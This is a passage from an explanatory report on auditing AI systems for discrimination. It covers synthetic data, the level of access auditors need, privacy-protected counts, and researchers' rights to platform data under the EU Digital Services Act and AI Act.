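Reweighting can also have little effect on large neural networks. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that its effect often faded as training continued. A network that can fit every training example involves less of a trade-off between accuracy for one group and accuracy for another. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that many fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed gaps by lowering accuracy for every group, including the one they were supposed to help.

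**Synthetic examples** are artificial records that fill a gap when real ones are unavailable. Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024), in *Chameleon*, describe a system that does this for photographs:

1. Find the broadest groups with fewer than a chosen number of pictures.
2. Work out a small set of additional pictures that would bring those groups up to the minimum.
3. Give an image generator a description, along with a real photograph and instructions about which part to change.
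4. Reject any result that differs too much from the existing collection or that human reviewers find unrealistic.

The second step can save a lot of work. Suppose a collection has 48 pictures of women aged 65 and over and 40 of rural people of that age, with eight pictures of rural women counted in both groups. If the minimum is 50 pictures per group, adding ten new pictures of older rural women is enough for both groups. But ten of the collection's 18 pictures of older rural women would then show people who do not exist.

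Erfanian and colleagues found that filling gaps this way significantly reduced an image model's performance gap for the groups concerned. They used DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. Newer generators produce more realistic pictures, but one trained on few pictures of older rural women may still produce stereotypes of them. The check against the existing collection could make this worse by rejecting accurate pictures that look unlike the few already there. A developer should test the finished model on pictures of real people that were used in neither training nor generation. Otherwise the model might perform well only on the generator's depictions of the group.

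### Should every gap be filled?

Some people object that better representation in a dataset can harm the group it is meant to help. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against including more Black faces in facial recognition data, because police would use the improved software against Black people. Buolamwini and Gebru observed that a group can be scarce in benchmarks and still be a frequent target, citing an investigation that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by the police and subjected to face recognition searches.

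Collecting the data can also do harm. In 2019 IBM released about a million photographs of faces, taken from the website Flickr, that were meant to make face recognition fairer. NBC News found that people in them had not consented. The same year, the New York Daily News reported that Google contractors had offered people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Some participants reportedly did not know what they were agreeing to. Google wanted the scans so that its phones would recognise all users equally well, but it suspended the project after the report.

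The strongest reply is that inaccurate software harms people too. If police will use face recognition anyway, fewer false matches make them less likely to arrest the wrong person. Being in a training set also differs from being in a police database. A photograph used only for training does not normally let the software name the person in it, although a company that keeps the photographs with names attached could later use them to identify people.

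That reply is persuasive if the amount of use stays the same, but more accurate software may encourage more use. If police run 1,000 searches with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, they get about 10 false matches. If the rate halves but they run 4,000 searches, they get about 20. Where an organisation uses the software also affects who is harmed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes some of the harm done by Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, to its decision to use face recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white communities. Customers there would have faced more false accusations than customers elsewhere even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

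## How much access does an auditor need?

Chen and colleagues could estimate how much of a gap more data would close because they trained the models themselves. Outside testers can rarely retrain a company's model, and what they can find out depends on what the company opens to them, by choice or because the law requires it:

- Through the public interface, testers use the product as customers do. This is enough to find a large disparity, such as the one in how Amazon's shopping assistant handled dialect, but typing limits the number of tests.
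- Through a query API, they can submit thousands of altered inputs and learn which features the system responds to.
- Aggregate statistics, such as the number of men and women a tool selected, can reveal a disparity in real decisions but not its cause.
- Individual records with the system's outputs let an auditor compare smaller groups. With a defensible causal graph, the auditor can also estimate how much of a gap runs through education or region.
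- Training data can show which groups are missing, if the auditor has outside figures to compare them with.
- Model internals let an auditor examine how a system represents race or sex, as Karvonen and Marks did when they edited activations.

One kind of access does not always make up for the lack of another. An auditor with a complete copy of a hiring model could not work out from it how many women it rejected last year, because that also depends on who applied. An auditor who can query a bank's lending model still needs realistic applicants to test it on. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) suggests using census data, which link ethnicity to features such as occupation, to estimate a fairness measure or at least the range it falls within.

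Documentation can matter as much as data. An auditor who knew that a health algorithm predicted cost would have good reason to ask whether cost was a fair measure of illness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives an example from Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only from a whistleblower in 2021.

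### The black-box debate

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors cannot assess a system rigorously by testing only its inputs and outputs. Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They cannot tell whether a biased answer comes from the model or from a filter around it, and they learn little about how to fix the bias. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

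Casper and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internals, along with its code, documentation and internal test results. Companies worry about trade secrets. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run any analysis through an interface that stops them from copying the model, or work in a secure research environment. For now, many outsiders have little choice of method, and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs.

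In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur look for the least access an auditor needs. They conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access because it produces evidence about the actual system, whereas the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Black-box tests also reveal less proprietary information, and an auditor can run them before release and reuse them when the vendor replaces the model.

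To decide whether an auditor needs more access than this, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as a 5-point gap in selection rates, and chooses what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a tool selects 52 per cent of 1,250 men and 48 per cent of 1,250 women. The gap is 4 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2 points.

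The company passes if the auditor presumes compliance, because a measured gap of 4 points is no evidence that the true gap exceeds the limit of 5. It fails if the auditor presumes a violation, because the measured gap is only (5 − 4) ÷ 2 = 0.5 standard errors below the limit, and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.64. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error would be 0.5 points. The measured gap would then be 2 standard errors below the limit, and the company would pass under either presumption.

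An audit that presumes compliance rewards a company for disclosing little, while one that presumes a violation gives it a reason to supply more data. New York City's rules under Local Law 144 call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not say which presumption applies. This is a flaw because a fair tool will not normally produce a statistically significant violation, however much data the employer supplies. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants to calculate the ratios that the city requires.

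In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how much each one's average prediction differed between two groups. They then trained neural networks to estimate those gaps as an auditor would. When the auditing network was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Letting it see the classifier's inner layers cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can estimate from queries.

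Internal access mattered most when the auditor had to detect a developer substituting false answers. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, so the exact figures will not apply to a commercial language model. Still, an auditor who wants to measure a gap but cannot see a model's internals could reasonably ask for more queries instead.

Seeing a model's scores as well as its decisions can reduce the number of queries. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed an audit that weighs the evidence after every query and stops when it is strong enough. The test statistic is:

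Λ = log(best fit with a gap above the tolerance ÷ best fit with a gap within the tolerance)

The "best fit" is the highest probability that any pair of selection rates in that range gives to the results so far. The audit reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56. One model predicted incomes from Californian census records and had a 9.2-point gap between men and women, against a tolerance of 5 points. The audit needed an average of 2,349 queries with access only to decisions, and 708 with access to logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. In a second dataset, where the gap was 17.2 points, the averages were 191 and 77.

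The comparison is not exact, because the logit audit compares average logits and uses a separate tolerance. Richer outputs also gave no consistent saving when Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared true positive rates, the shares of high earners whom the model correctly identified. For one model with a 7.5-point gap in those rates, 80 per cent of the audits with access only to decisions ended without a verdict.

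### What happens when auditors get restricted data

Companies often limit what they share in order to protect people's privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated the effect on audits of two models. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using 25,835 records. The other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using 221,702. The researchers compared three kinds of access, each of which has a counterpart in a real audit:

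- **Aggregate statistics.** The auditor gets only confusion matrices, which count a model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such tables to examine fraud detection in childcare allowances, and they later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.
- **Individual records with outputs.** The auditor gets records that include the model's predictions, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, or can run the records through the model.
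- **Individual records without outputs.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings and tries to rebuild it. La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group, rebuilt a family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023 and tested it on invented profiles.

Zaccour and colleagues first audited each model with complete data, then made the data worse and checked how often the new estimates stayed within the original 95 per cent range. When they removed 70 per cent of the records, only about 68 per cent of estimates did. With 1,000 parole records and a real 7-point gap against Black people, more than 10 per cent of samples wrongly showed a disadvantage for white people. Random sampling alone should produce fewer such errors, so the figure probably also reflects how the researchers resampled the data and retrained the model.

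Data minimisation, the principle of sharing only what a task requires, made audits unreliable only once the parole data lacked five to seven of the least important inputs, or the insurance data lacked two or three. This happens when auditors have to run the incomplete records through the model themselves. If the company attaches the model's original outputs to the records, leaving out an input does not change the measured gap. A company that wants to withhold some inputs should therefore at least supply the outputs.

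Small amounts of missing data distorted the estimates more when they affected only one group. The researchers deleted 1 per cent of the values in the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group alone. About 72 per cent of estimates stayed within the original range when auditors had the model's outputs, compared with 25 per cent when they had to rebuild the model. Rebuilding it also used up 70 per cent of the auditors' records.

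Synthetic records performed worst. One generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair regardless of the true disparity. Data from three others showed some of the difference between large and small disparities but understated it. The researchers had created the large disparities by moving 95 per cent of people with positive predictions into the disadvantaged group, so the size of the error could differ in real data. But the understatement also appeared in data they had not altered this way, which is a good reason for auditors to refuse synthetic records in place of real ones.

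### Counts with differential privacy

Aggregate counts held up much better, even after the researchers added noise to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result depends very little on whether any one person's record is in the data. For any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S, it requires:

P(result in S, given D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D₂)

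A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's presence can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.65. At ε = 0.05, the factor is at most 1.05.

A common way to do this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution to each count. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05. If a tool passed 45 of 150 women, an error of 2 would move the pass rate by 1.3 percentage points, and an error of 20 by 13.3 points. If it passed 4,500 of 15,000, an error of 20 would move the rate by only 0.13 points.

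The simulations showed the same pattern. Noisy counts gave reliable results unless ε was below 0.05 or there were fewer than 5,000 records. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 8 to 63 per cent of estimates fell within the original range, depending on the dataset and the size of the disparity. This was mainly because the sample was small, and Zaccour and colleagues thought an auditor would still be very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion.

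Heavily aggregated data, such as counts, also prevent auditors from investigating why a disparity exists or choosing different groups to compare, as Zaccour and colleagues point out in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025). At pymetrics, for instance, counts by sex alone would have missed most of the adverse impact on Black women. The researchers recommend publishing aggregate counts as a minimum and letting auditors analyse the full records in a secure environment.

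### Querying a platform's relevance scores

Researchers who buy test ads on Facebook cannot easily separate the platform's choices from the effects of competing advertisers and users' habits. They also have to guess viewers' race from their region. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes platform-supported auditing, in which approved researchers directly query the platform's relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or an advertisement. In an ad auction, the platform combines that prediction with each advertiser's bid, so the highest bidder can lose.

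An audit of a job ad would work like this:

1. The auditor recruits users who state their sex or race and whether they are qualified for the job, then uploads the ad and a separate list of users for each group.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for every user on the lists, keeping temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor.
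4. The auditor compares the groups, for example qualified men with qualified women.

The platform does not have to collect anyone's race, and the auditor never sees an individual's score or the platform's code. The noise is necessary because scores can reveal personal information. If a platform considers an ad for disability insurance highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled.

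The cost of privacy is a larger sample. Let α be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate at any score, δ the accepted chance of error, A the number of groups and Y the number of possible scores. Each group must then include at least this many qualified people:

without privacy: (2/α²) × ln(2AY/δ)

with privacy: (8/α²) × ln(3AY/δ)

With two groups, 100 possible scores, a 20-point tolerance and a 5 per cent chance of error, the auditor needs 450 people per group without privacy protection and 1,879 with it. Imana and colleagues show that the increase is usually about fourfold and never more than 6.34-fold, if ε is greater than α/2. The number rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks, and at 5 points the private audit would need about 30,000 qualified people in each group.

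A 20-point tolerance at each score is also very lenient. Suppose qualified men's scores ran evenly from 51 to 100 and qualified women's from 1 to 50. The share of each group at any given score would differ by only 2 percentage points, so the platform would pass even though every qualified man outscored every qualified woman. For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues suggest comparing the share of each group above a given score, which would expose the problem.

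The researchers had not yet tried the protocol with a platform. It relies on the platform to run its real algorithm honestly, and volunteers may differ from other users. Each question uses up part of a limited privacy budget, because repeated noisy answers about the same people reveal more about them. Even a successful audit would show that the algorithm scores two groups differently but would not explain why.

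### Could a fairer model work as well?

In the last step of an American disparate impact case, the worker must point to an equally effective practice with a smaller impact. With AI, the worker seems to need to build a rival model without the employer's data or computing power.

Even defining a less discriminatory model is difficult, because a model can look fairer on the data used to find it but lose that advantage with new people. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer and Raghavan (2024) therefore argue that a purely numerical definition cannot work and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

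Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, developed a way to estimate whether a better model exists without building it. They measure performance by loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions, and discrimination by the gap between two groups' average predicted scores. For each size of gap, they estimate the lowest loss that a model could achieve. The worker's expert would proceed as follows:

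1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the employer's model is and how much data it was trained on.
2. Train several small models on the sample, each with a different penalty for unequal scores.
3. Plot each model's loss against its gap and draw a curve through the best results.
4. Fit a formula to the curve and use it to predict the curve for models as large as the employer's.

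The formula has this form:

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(gap)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of training records. The Cs are constants, and s describes how loss changes with the gap. Because s does not depend on N or D, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

Suppose the small models reach a loss of 0.46 with a 20-point gap and 0.47 with a 12-point gap. If the formula predicts an improvement of 0.08 for models as large as the employer's, the predicted losses at that size are 0.38 and 0.39. The employer's model has a 20-point gap and a loss of 0.40, so a model with a 12-point gap and a slightly lower loss should be possible.

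The full formula has seven constants, three of them inside s, so the expert could fit it with as few as seven small models, though more would be better. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the expert is unlikely to find the best small models, and because their theory gives an upper limit on the lowest possible loss. Even so, if large models improve less than the formula predicts, the expert could report an alternative that does not exist. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, varying the size of the model but not the amount of data, and found that several sets of constants could fit the same results.

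It is also uncertain whether courts would accept such an estimate as proof. Cen and colleagues suggest that it could at least support a request for more access to the employer's model and data. Average loss can also hide a decline in accuracy for one group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures.

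The minimum access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out:

| Audit question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Does changing a name or dialect change the answer? | Public interface for a few tests, query API for thousands |
| Do selection rates differ between groups in real use? | Aggregate counts for each group and job |
| How much of the gap runs through education or region? | Individual records with outputs |
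| Does the model predict the wrong thing? | Documentation of its target, plus individual records with a better measure |
| Who is missing from the training data? | Training data or detailed counts from it, plus outside population figures |
| Could a fairer model perform as well? | Test data with the model's outputs, a sample of the training data, and the size of the model and its training set |
| How does the model represent race or sex? | Model internals |

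## What must platforms open to outside testers, and what has this delivered?

Social media companies used to give researchers a lot of data voluntarily, but have withdrawn much of that access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X, then called Twitter, ended its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. X's free academic service had allowed up to 10 million posts a month, while in 2023 X charged $5,000 a month for one million.

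Even while voluntary access lasts, the company controls the conditions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a collaboration between Meta and academics around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm because of the election and did not disclose the change, which made the platform look better at curbing misinformation than it normally was. The project's official observer supported regulation that would let researchers work independently.

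### Proposals for mandatory access

While the EU was drafting its rules, researchers asked for "real-time and comprehensive data access" through APIs. They also wanted older records and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares their behaviour. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The platforms replied that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly, although the platforms regularly sell such data.

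The researchers' demands came fairly close to unrestricted access. American proposals have usually given someone the job of deciding who gets in:

- **An oversight board.** In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared AI audits with audits in finance, health and environmental protection. They proposed a national system for reporting incidents, to help auditors decide what to examine, and a board to accredit outside auditors and help them get access. It remained an academic proposal.
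- **A science agency.** Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. Researchers would have sent their proposals to the National Science Foundation, and large platforms would have had to supply data for the ones it approved. Congress passed neither version, and the second lapsed in January 2025.
- **Regulators.** In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems. The recommendation was not binding, and ten months later a new administration revoked the previous one's main executive order on AI.

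Researchers who test language models have asked for less than mandated access. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support. The promise would have protected people who could already use a system, without requiring companies to give anyone new access.

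In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which would break the sites' terms of service. A US federal judge held that breaking those terms was not in itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. The sites could still block the academics.

The EU has gone furthest in requiring access, with the Digital Services Act of 2022. In 2025, Britain gave ministers the power to require access for online safety research, but Boutopoulou was still calling for better access in September 2026.

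### Which services and risks the Digital Services Act covers

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines. Article 33 defines these as services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of its population, and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

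*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists services from Meta, X, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok, AliExpress and Zalando among those designated. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services and ChatGPT can search the web. ChatGPT's duties begin in about December 2026, after a four-month delay.

Researchers can use the Act to study discrimination. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", which include negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The platforms must also consider how their recommendation algorithms and ad-selection systems affect these risks. A study of whether a platform shows fewer job advertisements to women would therefore fall within the risks the Act covers.

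The Act does not cover most of the AI systems that make decisions about individuals. A researcher could ask for data on how LinkedIn distributes job advertisements, but not for the scores that a hiring vendor such as pymetrics gives to applicants. The Act also does not cover banks' lending models or landlords' screening tools, however many people they affect.

### Public data

Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers access to data. Paragraph 12 requires very large platforms to let researchers use publicly visible data from their sites, in real time where technically possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. They do not have to work for a university, so a non-profit campaign group such as Global Witness could qualify.

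Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The company therefore assesses the people who want to study it, although the Commission can fine it for refusing without good reason.

Public data can answer only some questions about discrimination. An auditor could collect thousands of job advertisements and check whether their wording favours men, but the text does not show who saw them. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of advertisements. Meta's has broken down the reach of advertisements in the EU by age and sex, which can show that an advertisement reached more men than women, but not why.

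### Non-public data

To find the cause of a skew, an auditor would probably need data that the platform keeps to itself. Article 40(4) opens this data to "vetted researchers", whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project. Each EU country has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. Most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán.

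The system could not start until the Commission had settled the details. It did so in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Suppose a researcher at a Spanish university wants to know whether LinkedIn shows advertisements for well-paid jobs more often to men:

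1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough, then looks in LinkedIn's data catalogue, a description of the data it holds. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it does not list.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the Spanish regulator, which gives an initial opinion, or directly to the Irish one.
3. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to refuse or to send LinkedIn a "reasoned request", which sets out what data LinkedIn must provide, by when and how. The regulator can take longer if it explains the delay.
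4. LinkedIn has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides on the changes within another 15 days.
6. If LinkedIn still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. Arranging this can take 25 working days and the mediation itself another 40.

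If every stage took the longest time allowed, without extensions, the process would last 145 working days and 30 calendar days, so the researcher would wait nearly eight months to see any data.

The regulation gives wide-ranging examples of this data, including what each user saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, data on advertising targets and prices, and the results of A/B tests. The researcher could use users' profile information and a record of which advertisements they saw to compare men and women with similar careers. A/B tests could be even more useful, because if LinkedIn had tried two versions of its algorithm on randomly chosen users, the results might show whether the change itself had widened a gap.

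The regulator also chooses how the researcher gets the data. LinkedIn might transfer the records, or let the researcher analyse them in a secure environment without taking copies. Zaccour and colleagues recommended the second arrangement for audits. LinkedIn would have to supply documentation, such as explanations of what each column means, and could not restrict the researcher's choice of software. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can lead to stricter security.

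Regulators have more direct access. Under Article 40(1) to (3), the Commission and the platform's national regulator can demand data to check that a company is obeying the Digital Services Act, and can make it explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to the algorithms themselves. These powers cover only compliance with the Act, so an equality body investigating one woman's complaint about job advertisements could not use them.

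### No approvals in almost eleven months

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. In her lecture on 16 September, Weller reported that regulators had approved none. They appear to have approved none by early December either.

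Eighty working days from 19 May is 8 September, or slightly later with public holidays, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay by the time Weller spoke. Weller said regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. Some applications could therefore succeed eventually, but these rounds also make the 80-day limit a poor guide to how long researchers will wait.

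Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi, two academics in the Netherlands, have published a frank account of a refusal. In Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*,

 they describe applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. With a third colleague, they wanted to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to get through TikTok's API. The rest was not public, such as reports from users and internal guidelines for moderators. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, because the application failed five of the seven legal conditions:

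| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed: documents in the wrong language |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Not among the reported failures |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Failed: not enough proof |
| Need for the data and time period requested | Failed: not enough justification |
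| Research on systemic risks | Not among the reported failures |
| Free publication of the results | Failed: too little on publishing while protecting personal data |

The first failure shows how formal the process is. The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish. The Dutch regulator gave only an opinion, and Irish administrative law governed the decision.

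Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for part of this. They prepared the application like a research grant bid, but needed to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before regulators had published much of their guidance. They accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. Still, two members of the team had taken part in an official pilot project on this kind of access, so less experienced applicants are likely to struggle too. Universities with large legal departments will have an advantage over smaller ones.

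Other conditions limit who can apply and what they can study. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which normally rules out newspapers and may rule out campaign groups. ProPublica could not have used this route for its COMPAS investigation even if a platform had produced the scores. Researchers may be based outside the EU. They must apply separately for each platform, which slows comparisons between platforms. Weller described the data catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial, so applicants often have to guess what data a platform holds and then explain why they need it.

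A narrow reading of the word "data" could limit access further. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the 2025 regulation defines the word, and argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. That reading would exclude internal guidelines for moderators, for example, and would rule out most causal analysis.

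### Quotas, delays and missing videos

Researchers have had more success with public data, which platforms have had to provide since 2023, but access has often been poor. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data quality among the obstacles in the first year. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's Research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

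Quotas can rule out a large study even after a platform has approved it. TikTok initially limited users of its Research API to 1,000 requests a day, each returning up to 100 records. At that rate, a researcher would need at least 100 days to collect 10 million records, and some of the videos would have disappeared by then.

Missing data is harder to notice. In 2025 Carlos Entrena-Serrano and colleagues queried TikTok's API for videos that volunteers had seen in their feeds. The API returned no information for one in eight, including some advertisements and some of TikTok's own videos, and the researchers found no apparent reason. They discovered the gap only because they had an independent list of videos to check against the API's results.

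A gap of that size could distort an audit. Suppose women and men each post 800 videos, and the API omits 200 of the 1,600. If all 200 are by women, their share of the data falls from 50 to 43 per cent. An auditor might conclude that the platform attracts fewer women, or that it promotes their videos less. If the omissions are random, the shares will hardly change. The auditor cannot tell from the API alone whether the omissions are random.

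The Commission has begun to punish platforms for such problems. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act (Ford, 2025, *EU hits X with €120 million fine over breaking digital rules*). The fine covered misleading blue ticks on accounts and a poor advertising archive as well as researchers' access. On access, the Commission objected to restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*).

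The decision matters beyond X because it shows how the Commission interprets Article 40(12). On its reading, a platform may not use high prices to restrict research, turn people away because of where they work or live, or ban scraping in its terms of service. The Commission also rejected X's narrow view of what counts as research on systemic risks. That should help discrimination auditors, whose studies often begin with one kind of advertisement or one group of users.

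X had 90 working days to deal with the problems with its advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission announced in mid-July 2026 that it had approved X's action plan. The approval came more than seven months after the fine, and researchers will benefit only once X carries out the plan.

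Other cases have gone less far. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made access to public data too burdensome. It accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether researchers can sue a platform themselves. For now, most researchers depend on the Commission to act.

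On 4 December 2026 the European Commission opened a review of the whole Digital Services Act. In *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, it invites comments until 22 January 2027 and promises a result by November 2027. The announcement lists several provisions for review, such as complaint systems and out-of-court settlements, but not researchers' access. Academics can still raise the subject, because the list is not exhaustive and the Commission has invited them to respond. The review will also look at which services the Act covers, so it could reconsider whether a chatbot should be classed as a search engine.

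### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many systems the Digital Services Act leaves out, including software for hiring and credit scoring. But it gives access to public authorities and people they appoint, not to outside researchers or journalists in general.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, "full access" to a provider's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. Where appropriate, the provider must grant this access remotely, through an API or other means.

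The authority can get source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. General EU product safety law also lets these authorities acquire products under a cover identity and examine them. This could help an authority test a hiring tool without warning the vendor, if the vendor sells to customers it hasn't vetted.

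Equality bodies get a smaller role under Article 77. They can obtain documentation that the Act requires and, if it is not enough to show whether discrimination occurred, ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test. These powers might have helped the Dutch institute that ruled against Meta without seeing its algorithm. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to place targeted job advertisements. However, Meta could argue that its algorithm delivers every kind of advertisement and is not intended for jobs in particular.

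These powers will be of little use for hiring and credit systems until December 2027, when their providers must produce the documentation under the amended timetable. The date for AI built into regulated products is August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from most of the requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool that no authority has the right to inspect under these rules.

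Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the company's documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. It can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

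The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so this power is available well before the main powers over hiring software. It is less certain whether the Commission will use it to look for discrimination. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, but the code of practice that many developers follow always requires them to assess four other risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They may also have to consider discrimination, depending on the model.

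### A right to data or a right to ask questions

Name-swapping tests require sending questions to a model and seeing the answers. Article 92 lets the Commission do this through an API. The API in Article 74 instead delivers a provider's datasets.

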